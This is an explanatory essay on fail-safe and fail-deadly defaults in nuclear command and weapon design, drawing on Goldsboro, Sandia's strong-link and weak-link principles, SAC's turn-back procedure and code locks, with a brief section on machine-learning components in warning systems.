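# Fail-Safe and Fail-Deadly Defaults in Nuclear Weapon Systems

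## What fail-safe and fail-deadly mean in a nuclear system

A nuclear weapon system's default is what it does when no valid signal arrives from the people who command it. In a fail-safe system, a fault or a missing signal leaves the weapon unusable or the order unexecuted. In a fail-deadly system, the loss of contact or command permits retaliation or directly triggers it. Engineers and military planners have to choose the default years ahead because nobody may be left to make the decision when it takes effect.

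"Fail-safe", the older of the two terms, comes from ordinary engineering. *Fail-Safe*, a US Department of Energy glossary entry, defines a fail-safe unit as one that becomes safe, and remains safe, if a component fails or loses the energy that activates it. The railway air brake that George Westinghouse patented in 1869 works this way. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and every car applies its brakes with air from its own tank. In a simpler design, compressed air from the locomotive pushes the brakes on, so a burst hose leaves the train with no brakes. This difference is called failure direction, which in a nuclear system means whether a fault moves the system toward use or away from it. A design is fail-safe only against the kinds of loss its designer had in mind. In Westinghouse's brake, for example, a slow enough leak can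 empty the pipe without setting off the emergency brakes.

According to a note in Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, the safe conditions should be defined for each application. This is easy for a bomb in a burning aircraft, since everyone wants it inert, but not for a country under nuclear attack. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, applies "fail safe" and "fail deadly" to what a force does without input from the centre. He also writes of states that cannot risk having their force "fail impotent". The same failure can be impotent to a planner who worries about deterrence and safe to one who worries about accidents. In nuclear usage, a "safe" failure is one that leads away from use, even if that weakens deterrence.

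### The always and never requirements

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines the American goal through two requirements, called "always" and "never." A weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason.

According to *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023), every nuclear state has to trade protection against an unwanted launch for the ability to respond to an attack, or the reverse. Before any crisis starts, a government can give lower-level commanders the ability to fire. This shortens the response to an attack but removes layers of authorization that might have stopped an unwanted launch. If the government keeps tight central oversight instead, its response is slower and its arsenal is more exposed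 to a first strike on its weapons or leaders.

A well-built system can satisfy both requirements when a clear order arrives, but silence is ambiguous. A crew hears nothing on an ordinary peaceful day, and it also hears nothing after an enemy has killed the president. Read strictly, the always requirement does not cover the second case, because the president never authorized a launch. Planners who want a fail-deadly design stretch the requirement to cover the order the president would have given. Once they do, any single fixed response to silence will be wrong in one of the two situations.

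| | Weapons used | Weapons not used |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Retaliation, as planned | No response to a real attack: the error a fail-safe default risks |
| **No attack** | Nuclear use without cause: the error a fail-deadly default risks | Peace, as planned |

Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, describes the same two errors for a living president, who under intense time pressure might fail to respond to a real attack or order a nuclear response to a false warning. The corresponding errors in a warning system are missed attacks and false alarms.

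Let *p* be the probability that an attack caused a given silence, *M* the harm of failing to respond to a real attack, and *F* the harm of launching when there was none. A fail-deadly default, which treats silence as grounds for launch, does less expected harm than holding back only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, an attack must be more likely than not to have caused the silence. Radio links fail for many ordinary reasons, so when silence is the only evidence, *p* is far below one half.

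The Soviet designers evidently did not rely on lost communication alone. According to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, command centers could issue a launch order on their own only if they had lost communication with the leadership and had firm evidence of an attack, such as sensors detecting nuclear explosions inside the country. The extra condition raises *p* a great deal, but it also adds sensors, which can themselves fail either toward a launch or against one.

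The formula leaves out deterrence, which is the subject of most of the disagreement. Retaliation after the missiles have landed may save nobody, in which case *M* is small and a fail-deadly default looks indefensible. Its supporters answer that an enemy who expects retaliation whatever happens to the leadership has less reason to attack. If they are right, the choice of default changes how often attacks occur, so a calculation that starts when communications go silent cannot show which default is better.

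### The weapon, the order and the warning

Designers set defaults at three separate levels, and much confusion about whether a country's force "is" fail-safe comes from running them together.

At the level of the weapon, the concern is how a warhead behaves when damaged. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, defines an abnormal environment, usually a fire or crash, as one in which the weapon must remain safe but need not stay fully reliable. This removes most of the conflict between making a weapon always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise, because a weapon in an accident does not need to work. Designers can therefore let the accident disable the weapon, using strong links (switches that keep firing energy out until a unique signal arrives) and weak links (vital parts that fail before the strong links do).

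At the level of the order, the default governs what crews do without word from above. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, describes a procedure that the service named "Fail Safe". Bombers flew toward their targets on warning of an attack, then turned for home at a set point on the route unless they had received a "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft. The other 5% is a rough measure of the default's drawback, because in a real war those crews would have turned back despite a valid order. The wartime figure could have been much worse, since nobody was attacking the transmitters during the tests.

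The third default concerns the warning of attack. If a radar station stops reporting, operators can treat the silence as a sign that no attack is coming, and risk missing one, or as a sign that an enemy has destroyed the station, and risk a false alarm. A sensor can also report things that are not there, and the U.S. Air Force expected its future radars to be prone to such false targets. It sensibly did not want to launch missiles on an uncertain warning, because they could not turn back if the alert proved false, but it was willing to launch bombers, which could. A state can tolerate more error in its warning system when it can still reverse its orders. The memorandum went too far, however, in claiming that launching the bombers would carry no risk. Donnell records two crashes of nuclear-armed B-52s on airborne alert, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, that caused significant radiological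 contamination.

A nuclear force can be fail-safe at one level and fail-deadly at another. American designers worked in the 1970s and 1980s to ensure that an accident would leave a warhead inert. In the same Cold War force, Narang points out, the crew of a missile submarine could use its weapons even after losing communication with the national command. The warhead design was fail-safe, but the submarine's handling of launch orders was fail-deadly in the permissive sense, because losing contact neither triggered a launch nor prevented one. Narang is describing the crew's physical ability to launch, and whether they also had the authority depended on standing orders.

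In the Soviet system, a message could reverse the default. According to Podvig, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" once the early-warning system detected an attack, which enabled the transmission of a launch order. A reserve command post could then act if it lost contact with Moscow and explosions were confirmed. Loss of contact did not lead to a launch unless the preliminary command had been given. Perimeter, a system of command missiles that transmit the launch order in flight, was one of several channels for delivering the order.

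Other states may make a similar switch more gradually, as a crisis develops. Arceneaux calls this conditional control. Leaders keep weapons under central authority in peacetime, then assemble them, remove the technical locks and pass the ability to fire down the chain early in a crisis. Pakistan is Narang's main example. It probably stores its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, but if the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would likely prepare its short-range Nasr missiles for field use. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that this part of the force must fail deadly if communication with the batteries breaks down. Narang admits that much of this is inference, because states guard their command arrangements closely. If the inference is right, the change to a more dangerous default comes when crews are under the most strain and information is worst.

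### A broken part, a lost signal and a real order

The Department of Energy definition treats a failed component and a loss of activation energy together. This is reasonable for a brake, but in a nuclear system a broken part and a lost signal are different problems, and a designer has to distinguish both from a deliberate order.

Engineers can burn or crush a part to find out which way it fails, and they need to, because intuition is unreliable. Early American weapon safety rested on unproven assumptions that soldered joints would open in an accident, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the bomb into a dud. According to Donnell, some short circuits could instead lead to further faults and more dangerous situations.

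When a signal is lost, the receiver may still be working perfectly, so inspecting it will not reveal whether a power cut or a war caused the silence. More reliable radios reduce the number of silences with harmless causes, but they don't help operators identify the cause of those that still occur.

A real order must therefore be something that damage or silence could not produce. Sandia's engineers faced this problem with bombs. A bomb that falls from an aircraft by accident goes through essentially the same environment as one dropped on purpose, so sensors that detect the fall cannot distinguish the two. The engineers solved this with the unique signal, a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, which makes it evidence of human intent. The "go" word radioed to bombers served the same purpose.

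A fail-safe system acts only on a message that is hard to produce by accident, but any cut cable could trigger a fail-deadly system that acted on lost contact alone. Real designs therefore add the second and third conditions.

### Why decapitation creates demand for fail-deadly designs

Despite that weakness, states are drawn to fail-deadly designs mostly because they fear a decapitation strike, an attack meant to destroy a state's leadership and command links before it can order retaliation. Command systems are tempting targets because they are much smaller than the forces they control. According to Cold War estimates, between 1 and 5 percent of either superpower's warheads would be enough to incapacitate the other's command system, even though many individual weapons would survive.

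A strike on the leadership might prevent retaliation by a purely fail-safe force, because the surviving crews would wait for an order that never came. A fail-safe default therefore gives an attacker a reason to target the leadership. The strongest argument for a fail-deadly default is that it removes this reason.

A state has other remedies. It can build command posts that survive an attack, in deep bunkers or in aircraft, and Podvig regards this as a normal and even essential part of running a nuclear force. China, on Narang's reading, is confident enough in its ability to respond after a nuclear strike that it accepts the risk of failing safe. A state can also try to decide before the attack lands. The United States has built the capability to respond while under attack, but that moves the danger to the warning system, and Winnefeld thinks the resulting time pressure creates unacceptable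 risks of both errors in the table.

The demand is therefore greatest where a state cannot build a robust command system or risk much delay. Arceneaux finds that states with vulnerable command systems face pressure to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, before an adversary can take away their ability to retaliate. It is more doubtful that the large powers still need designs from the 1970s and 1980s. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that priorities have changed, and that dangerous features that seemed necessary in the Cold War should not be kept or revived.

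### Components that learn from examples

In all of these systems, somebody chose the default and could write it down, such as the turn-back point on the bomber's route or the conditions in the Soviet command post. That is harder with machine learning, because a model gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers might supply a large set of sensor readings with the correct label for each, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. No engineer writes down what the model does on inputs outside those examples, and it will usually give some answer anyway. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Nuclear warning is especially exposed to this problem because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on. AI is likely to enter nuclear systems at the warning level.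 Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing American systems already use semi-automated technology there to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how information is processed, verified and presented. Podvig also worries about automation in the assessment of warning data, and much less about whether a person or a circuit turns the final key. One partial remedy is abstention, in which the model outputs "cannot judge" instead of an answer. Designers who add it still have to decide whether to treat that output as an all-clear, an alarm, or a reason to call a human operator.

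## Nuclear bombs designed so that accident damage disables them

American engineers learned to design warheads that accident damage would disable, but only after about two decades and several crashes. The first bombs hardly needed this protection because crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon and inserted it shortly before use, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Before that, an accident could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, explain that the growing risk of a surprise attack left no time for this assembly.

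From the late 1950s the United States deployed "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the nuclear material was built permanently into the explosive. This left only switches and other controls to prevent an accidental detonation. In 1958, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the remaining risk a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero".

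### The two bombs at Goldsboro

In the early hours of 24 January 1961, a B-52 crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs aboard, each of about four megatons. The bomber had been on airborne alert over the Atlantic when the crew of a refuelling tanker noticed fuel leaking from its right wing. The leak grew until the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes, and the pilot lost control while preparing to land. Five of the eight men survived. They reported that both bombs were still in place when the crew bailed out, with all the switches at "safe".

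Before dropping a Mark 39 in normal use, the crew pulled safety pins out of the bomb with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. They also sent an electrical signal that moved the bomb's arm/safe switch to "arm". The remaining steps happened automatically. As the bomb left the aircraft, rods slid out of it and started a small generator, which fired a battery and started a timer. Pressure switches closed on the way down, a parachute opened, a second battery supplied high voltage, and a crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

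At Goldsboro the aircraft broke apart at about 9,000 feet, and the strain on the lanyards pulled the pins from both bombs, so the arming sequence could begin without the crew. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) records how far the sequence went in each bomb. Bickelman worked for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, and had flown to the site on the day of the crash.

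| Part | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full cycle | Stopped by the impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts wrecked |

The first bomb came down under its parachute and landed upright in a field, with its nose 18 inches into the soil. Its crush switch sent the firing signal on impact, and only the arm/safe switch, which was still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

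The second bomb probably separated at only 2,000 to 3,000 feet. It fell freely and buried itself at least 15 feet deep. Bickelman concluded that its explosive had not detonated after diggers found the bomb's parts inside the hole, though people at the site had thought a chemical explosion made the crater. In a 1987 history of the American weapon safety program, quoted at length in *The final switch* (Wellerstein 2013), R. N. Brodie wrote that the explosive went off on impact. Bickelman's account is better evidence because he was there for the excavation. Searchers never recovered a part that contained uranium, and the Air Force bought the right to control digging on the land.

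The indicator on the second bomb's arm/safe switch unexpectedly read "arm". The impact had turned the indicator drum, but it had also torn the switch's moving parts away from their contacts, so the switch could not pass current. The bomb was not close to detonating in any case, because its high-voltage battery had never fired. But the crash had moved the same kind of switch that kept the first bomb from detonating. The switch failed harmlessly by luck, because nobody had designed its contacts to break first.

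### Two Sandia verdicts on one switch

Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and that Sandia's parts in the first bomb had performed as expected for a weapon that left the aircraft in a safe condition. J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, who wrote a second Sandia analysis that February, also found that the switch had worked as intended. But they worried about the lanyards. A program to remove them was already under way, and they wanted it sped up for every bomb of this family on airborne alert.

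Eight years later Parker Jones, then the supervisor of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reexamined the accident and reached a much harsher conclusion. Vermont Public's *Document sheds new light on the time the U.S. almost nuked itself* (2013) reports that his memo became public only after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it and gave it to *The Guardian*. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), one had no effect in the air and the bomber's breakup defeated two more. That left what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. A short circuit that moved the switch could have made the bomb explode. Jones judged the Mark 39 not safe enough for airborne alert in the B-52, because a disintegrating bomber was likely to release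 its bombs in nearly the normal way.

Bickelman and Jones agreed about what had happened to the first bomb. Bickelman was checking whether each part had met its specification, and the switch had. Jones wanted to know how much protection remained once the other safeguards were gone. That depends on how easily the switch could have operated, and it needed only a 28-volt signal, the aircraft's ordinary supply voltage. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, an engineer mentions "30-some incidents" in which such switches had operated inadvertently. In slides from 2011, Donnell counts 25 between 1961 and 1981, caused by equipment malfunction or human error. Neither count comes with the number of switches in service, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. The incidents still show that Jones was right to distrust a bomb whose safety depended on a single switch of this kind.

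An implosion bomb is hard to set off by accident because the charges around its core must all fire at the same moment. Some people therefore doubt that Goldsboro was dangerous. Wellerstein answers that this difficulty doesn't apply, because the first bomb's own firing system, which was designed to fire those charges together, was running.

### Damage does not reliably make a dud

After Goldsboro, engineers could no longer assume that an accident would look different from an attack. They had also counted on melted solder and short circuits to disable a damaged bomb. Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s put these expectations into large tables of probabilities and built computer models and fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine) to calculate the chance of an accidental detonation.

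Plummer and Greenwood call this a "fatal flaw" because some of the assumptions had no technical basis and better calculations could not fix them. In their view, the engineers were relying on the accident to turn charred insulation or melted solder into a safety device. But a burned circuit board may either stop conducting or conduct along a new path. When Sandia eventually tested cables, circuit boards and switches in accident conditions, Donnell reports, the parts behaved unpredictably and could pass electricity to the circuits that charge the firing system.

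The models also considered one kind of damage at a time, but real accidents could combine several. In December 1964, a B-58 with five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, hit a concrete manhole box and caught fire. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, notes that the bombs' designers had not anticipated extreme cold together with intense heat. Designers were also unlikely to foresee an accident three days earlier at a missile silo in South Dakota, where repeatedly removing and reinserting a fuse set off a small rocket and a 1.2-megaton warhead fell about 75 feet to the silo floor.

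Sandia's answer was a concept it calls assured safety, which requires a weapon to stay safe in any accident, including accidents nobody has imagined. This is easier to achieve than correctly forecasting every crash, because designers can arrange for severe damage to always disable the weapon.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Serious work on the redesign began after the crashes in Spain and Greenland. Its three principles are isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. The second and third each address a problem that the previous principle does not solve.

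Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts that could produce a nuclear explosion. Designers put those parts inside an exclusion region, a volume surrounded by a barrier. The barrier has to block every kind of energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Designers then don't have to predict what burned wiring elsewhere in the bomb will do, because stray current can flow through it without reaching the firing system. The barrier must still let some energy through when a proper order is given, or the weapon could not be used.

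The barrier therefore needs a gate, called the strong link, which lets energy through only after it receives the unique signal. Incompatibility means that nothing in an accident should be able to open this gate. At Goldsboro, 28 volts on the right wire would have armed the first bomb. A strong link needs a specific pattern of two kinds of pulse, often 24 pulses long. A random source that produced each kind half the time would match a 24-pulse pattern about once in 17 million tries (2²⁴). Most strong links allow only one try, and lock if a pulse arrives out of order. But electrical faults are not random in this way. A loose wire might produce the same pulse over and over, so engineers also check that the pattern does not resemble anything a fault or a crash would readily generate.

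A weapon generally has two strong links in series, of different types, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat both. Both links are mechanical, which Plummer and Greenwood attribute to the need for predictable behaviour.

A hot enough fire will melt or break even a strong link, and energy could then get in. Inoperability means that the weapon can no longer work by the time that happens. The weapon needs its weak link in order to detonate, and this part fails permanently at a fairly low level of heat or other stress. The weak link is commonly the capacitor that stores the electrical charge for the detonators, made of materials that melt at fairly low temperatures.

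Donnell's slides give illustrative temperatures for a fire, with a weak link that fails at 300°F and a strong link that fails at 1,100°F. Below 300°F, the weapon might still work, but the strong link keeps energy out. Between the two temperatures, the weapon is disabled and the strong link still keeps energy out. Above 1,100°F, the strong link may no longer be a barrier, but the capacitor that serves as the weak link has already failed. The weapon is therefore never both able to detonate and open to stray energy. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to seeing whether a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar melts first.

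The weak link is sure to fail before the strong link only if both heat up together. A fire on one side of the bomb could in principle heat the strong link first, so designers try to put the two next to each other. In the first generation, which dates from the early 1970s, the capacitor that served as the weak link was sometimes too far from the strong link, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have compromised the strong link before the capacitor failed. A later design reduced this problem by using a small explosive pellet as both gate and weak link. The strong link holds the pellet out of line with the detonator and the main charge, and heat disables the pellet.

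In some accidents, the weak link stays intact and the strong links keep the bomb safe. Wolfgang gives the example of a power line falling on a weapon during transport. The current does not heat the weak link enough to destroy it, so the bomb could still work, and safety depends on the two strong links. If the transport vehicle's fuel then catches fire, the strong links may eventually soften, and safety then depends on the heat destroying the weak link, which disables the bomb.

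The price is a weapon that nobody can use after a bad fire, even if the president orders it.

### One in a billion and one in a million

In March 1968 Carl Walske, chairman of the committee linking the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set two numerical limits for the never requirement. Engineers still call them the Walske criteria. Both apply before the weapon has received the signals that prepare it for use.

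The first covers normal environments, meaning the storage, transport, handling and alert duty that a weapon should survive in full working order. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation in these conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The second covers abnormal environments, such as fires, crashes, lightning and submersion, and sets a limit of one in a million for each accident or exposure. Most weapons never experience the abnormal environments to which this looser limit applies.

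Under the first criterion, ten thousand weapons with a risk of one in a billion each have a combined risk of roughly one in 100,000, or about one in three million a year if they serve for 30 years. If there is one accident a year, the second criterion adds another one in a million. Both annual figures are close to the goal that the National Security Archive attributes to the safety review of the late 1960s, an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons.

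The criteria concern nuclear yield, so the contamination from the crashes in Spain and Greenland would not have violated them. They also do not cover deliberate attempts to use a weapon without authority, which code locks are meant to prevent.

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes how designers meet the criteria by combining three safety subsystems, each with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. All three protect the weapon in normal conditions, and multiplying their probabilities gives at most one in a billion. Designers count on only two of them in an accident, which gives at most one in a million.

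This multiplication works only if the subsystems fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 involved a single cause that defeated both accident subsystems, perhaps a crushing blow from a certain angle, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the limit, however good each subsystem was separately. Sandia's engineers therefore try to make the subsystems unlike each other, with different materials, operating principles, positions and even design teams. Brewer warns that people are tempted to claim independence without a sufficient technical basis.

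The accident record gives a sense of scale. Between 1950 and 1980, American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents. If every weapon had just met the one-in-a-million standard, and each accident counted once, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation across all of them would have been

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³² ≈ 0.000032,

or about 3 in 100,000. This is not an estimate of the risk that the country actually ran. Most of those weapons predate the standard, and many relied on switches like the one at Goldsboro. Some of the earliest had no nuclear capsule inside and could not have produced a nuclear explosion at all.

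### Why safety cannot be "tested in"

Nobody could measure these probabilities, because it would take too many tests. If a subsystem fails once in a thousand accidents, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to one half at 693 tests. Brewer therefore says that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence that one subsystem meets its requirement, and only for one set of conditions. For 95 percent confidence, it would take about 3,000. Testing the one-in-a-million figure directly would take almost 700,000 tests without a failure for 50 percent confidence, and many of those tests would destroy the hardware.

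Destructive tests are expensive, and Donnell argues that no number of them would be enough, because nobody knows the full range of possible accidents. Engineers who test a weapon in a thousand identical fires learn little about how it would behave in a fire that follows a crushing impact and a lightning strike. The same problem limits what engineers can learn from testing machine-learning components.

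Sandia therefore says that safety cannot be "tested in" and has to come from the design. The design relies on physical properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. A material with a low melting point melts at the same temperature whether the heat comes from jet fuel, missile propellant or a burning truck. Engineers can measure that property on a small sample, control it in the factory and check it again as the weapon ages. They do not need to predict which accident will happen if any accident hot enough to threaten the strong link will also destroy the weak link.

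They also prefer passive safety features to active ones. A physical barrier is passive because it starts in its safe state and only has to stay there. Brewer's example of an active feature is a car's air bag, which protects nobody unless something triggers it. An active feature's weakness is the reverse of a fail-deadly system's, since a missing signal keeps it from acting and leaves it in the dangerous state.

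The argument is strong, but it does not prove that a weapon meets the numerical criteria. Brewer acknowledges that Sandia *asserts* this on the basis of first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Sandia has a separate department whose job is to challenge these assertions, created in 1968 with its own funding and its own line to senior management. This arrangement is sensible, though the department's members still work for the laboratory whose designs they assess.

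### The older weapons and the risk that remains

A better design did not make the thousands of weapons already in service any safer. In the 1970s Sandia's experts reviewed the stockpile and could not predict, for any weapon, at what point certain accident conditions would make a nuclear detonation likely. They could not even show analytically "how 'unsafe' a weapon was", in Brodie's words. Nobody could therefore demonstrate that the weapons were safe, though the review did not find that they were about to explode.

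According to the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote in 1974 that seven air-delivered weapons needed to be retired or modified. To make the case, his colleagues took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to meetings. William Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer who later wrote a history of this work, recalled that the "Burned-Board Briefing" angered defense officials, who took it as an attack on their management. Stevens was part of the dispute, so his account of the officials' motives should be read with some caution, but the delay is well documented. The Pentagon accepted in principle in 1979 that four weapons needed urgent attention, and the same four still worried Brodie years later.

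Senior officials had decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no accidental detonation had ever occurred. This was poor reasoning, since a dangerous stockpile could have had the same record as a very safe one. Even if each of the 32 accidents had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of them caused one.

Replacing the older weapons took decades. In 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned the peacetime loading of a short-range missile that carried the W69 warhead on alert bombers because of doubts about its safety. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still lacked strong links that required a unique signal and had no room for them in their firing systems. In 2012, Wolfgang reported that all modern American weapons follow the three principles.

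Even a weapon that follows them carries some risk. Stevens wrote that the public should understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Brodie concluded that an assembled nuclear weapon always has a "nonzero probability" of detonating unintentionally, and that as long as the United States keeps such weapons on combat-ready systems, it cannot claim in an absolute sense to be doing everything it can for safety. Crews could cut the risk almost to nothing by storing the nuclear material separately again, but they would lose the readiness that the military gained by giving up separate capsules in the 1950s.

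## American bombers and missiles that wait for an order

Strong links and weak links keep an accident from setting off a warhead, but they cannot stop a crew from attacking by mistake. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated America's long-range bombers and missiles, guarded against such an attack with its "Fail Safe" procedure. Bombers turned for home at a set point unless they had received the "go" word.

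### Taking off before anyone has decided

SAC adopted the procedure because it feared a surprise attack on its airfields. From October 1957 it kept some aircraft loaded and ready to take off within 15 minutes. According to an official history by the Strategic Air Command (1991), this alert force included 11 percent of SAC's bombers and tankers in 1957, a third in 1960 and half by July 1961.

Fifteen minutes was very little time for Washington to decide on a nuclear war. In its 1958 memorandum, the U.S. Air Force complained of poor early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the alert force. "Fail Safe" eased the last two problems by separating the decision to take off from the decision to attack. The Air Force chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that he had already instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert bombers automatically in a defense emergency. While they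 were in the air, the president could decide whether to attack.

The turn-back point varied with every mission. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that a crew ordered to continue had to check the order with its base, verify the message and the frequency, and wait for a further confirmation. Headquarters could still recall the aircraft until it dropped its bombs. A radio failure before the turn-back point sent the bomber home. Once the crew had accepted the order and passed that point, the default reversed, and a radio failure could prevent a recall and leave the bomber flying to its target.

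This is why a false "go" word was so dangerous. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, SAC accidentally transmits attack orders to its bombers. Burr (2010), a historian of nuclear policy, describes a film that the Air Force made in 1963 and 1964 to counter such stories but apparently never showed to the public. By the late 1950s, SAC was also calling the procedure "Positive Control", which describes the rule better than "fail-safe" because crews needed a positive order to continue.

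### What a 95 percent link means under each default

The table is for a force of 100 bombers. It uses the 95% success rate that the Air Force reported for the "go" word, and the recall message is assumed to have the same rate.

| Default | The president orders war | The warning was false |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back unless told to go | 95 go on, 5 turn back | All 100 turn back |
| Go on unless told to turn back | All 100 go on | 95 turn back, 5 go on |

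With the second default, five crews would hear nothing and attack the Soviet Union without an order.

Planners can make up for crews that wrongly turn back. If they want 100 bombers to continue, they can launch about 105. Extra aircraft only add to the danger of a mistaken attack, because a single bomber that misses its recall could start a war. If each aircraft has an independent 95% chance of hearing the recall, the chance that at least one of 100 misses it is

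1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

Even if each aircraft had a 99.9% chance of hearing it, the risk would still be about one in ten.

The figure of 95% may also be too high. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history, describes a test called NOAHS ARK that ran from November 1957 to January 1958. Crews flew along 12 general routes and tried to pick up the "go" code from ground stations before the turn-back point. Only 50 of the 65 missions (77%) succeeded. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because a mission could include several aircraft and the Air Force may have counted other tests. But if the lower rate applied to individual aircraft, each error in the table would involve 23 bombers instead of five.

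SAC blamed the failures mainly on poor crew briefings and on supporting facilities, then built a better radio system, which had four ground stations by March 1960. The system worked well in peacetime, but Wainstein and colleagues point out that nuclear explosions could black out its signals and that its transmitters were fixed and unprotected. An attack could therefore cut off many aircraft at once, and under the fail-safe default they would all return home.

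The default mattered even more once SAC began keeping armed bombers in the air. During its first test of this airborne alert, in late 1958, headquarters sent crews frequent messages that needed no answer. A different form of the same message would have committed them to combat. The routine messages helped crews tell a quiet radio from a dead one. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC kept an average of 65 B-52s in the air with more than 200 weapons. If those crews had been under orders to attack when they lost contact, and the radio link had been 95% reliable, about three of the bombers would have flown to their targets.

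### Missiles have no turn-back point

The turn-back procedure depends on the decision to attack staying open while the weapon is on its way. Nobody can recall a missile, so any safeguard has to work before launch.

If the warning is uncertain, a government must either launch early or wait and risk losing missiles and command posts. In 1960 the Air Force asked a group of consultants, the Winter Study Group, to examine its command systems. The group rejected a strategy that relied entirely on quick reaction, because the chances of missing an attack or retaliating against a false one were "too great". It wanted a command system that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to make a snap judgment.

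The argument is sound, but such a system was hard to build. Hardened command centers were of limited use while the communications between them remained exposed. The Air Force recognized that political leaders probably would not fire without definite proof of an attack, so its missiles would have to "ride out" the first strike.

### Code locks and the cost of a lost code

Nothing in the aircraft physically enforced the bombers' turn-back rule. Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whom Burr quotes, wrote that no electronic interlock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Looking back, he was amazed by the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity.

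A permissive action link puts part of this control inside the weapon. It is a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), these locks were increasingly used from the early 1960s and replaced mechanical combination locks. The system requires two codes, entered at the same time or nearly the same time, so that one person cannot unlock the weapon alone. Once unlocked, the weapon still needs the unique signal and must then sense the conditions of a real flight to the target before it can detonate.

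The early electromechanical locks had four-digit codes, which allowed 10,000 combinations. Later versions had six or twelve digits, and most locked up after a limited number of wrong attempts, which prevented anyone from trying every code. With a six-digit code, someone allowed ten guesses would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.

The default is fail-safe, since a missing code leaves the weapon locked. The military objection is that the lock can disarm a force that has survived an attack. If the people who hold the codes die, or their message does not get through, a crew may have an intact weapon but no way to use it in a real war. The limit on guesses adds to the risk, because a crew that makes too many mistakes under stress can lock itself out of its own weapon.

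This objection is strong for a country that expects a decapitation strike. Leaders can reduce the risk by storing the codes in more places or giving them to commanders in advance, but then more people can unlock the weapons without a current order. Delegating authority in advance has the same effect, even if nobody hands over a code. The lock is most useful if crews don't have the codes in peacetime but reliably receive them in war, which depends on communications that survive the attack.

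### Two votes for fifty missiles

The Minuteman missile, which SAC first put on alert in 1962, shows how hard it is to build a fail-safe default into a large electrical system. Wainstein and colleagues describe squadrons of 50 missiles with five underground control centers, any two of which could launch all 50. This arrangement prevented one crew from starting a war on its own, but still let the squadron fire after losing three centers.

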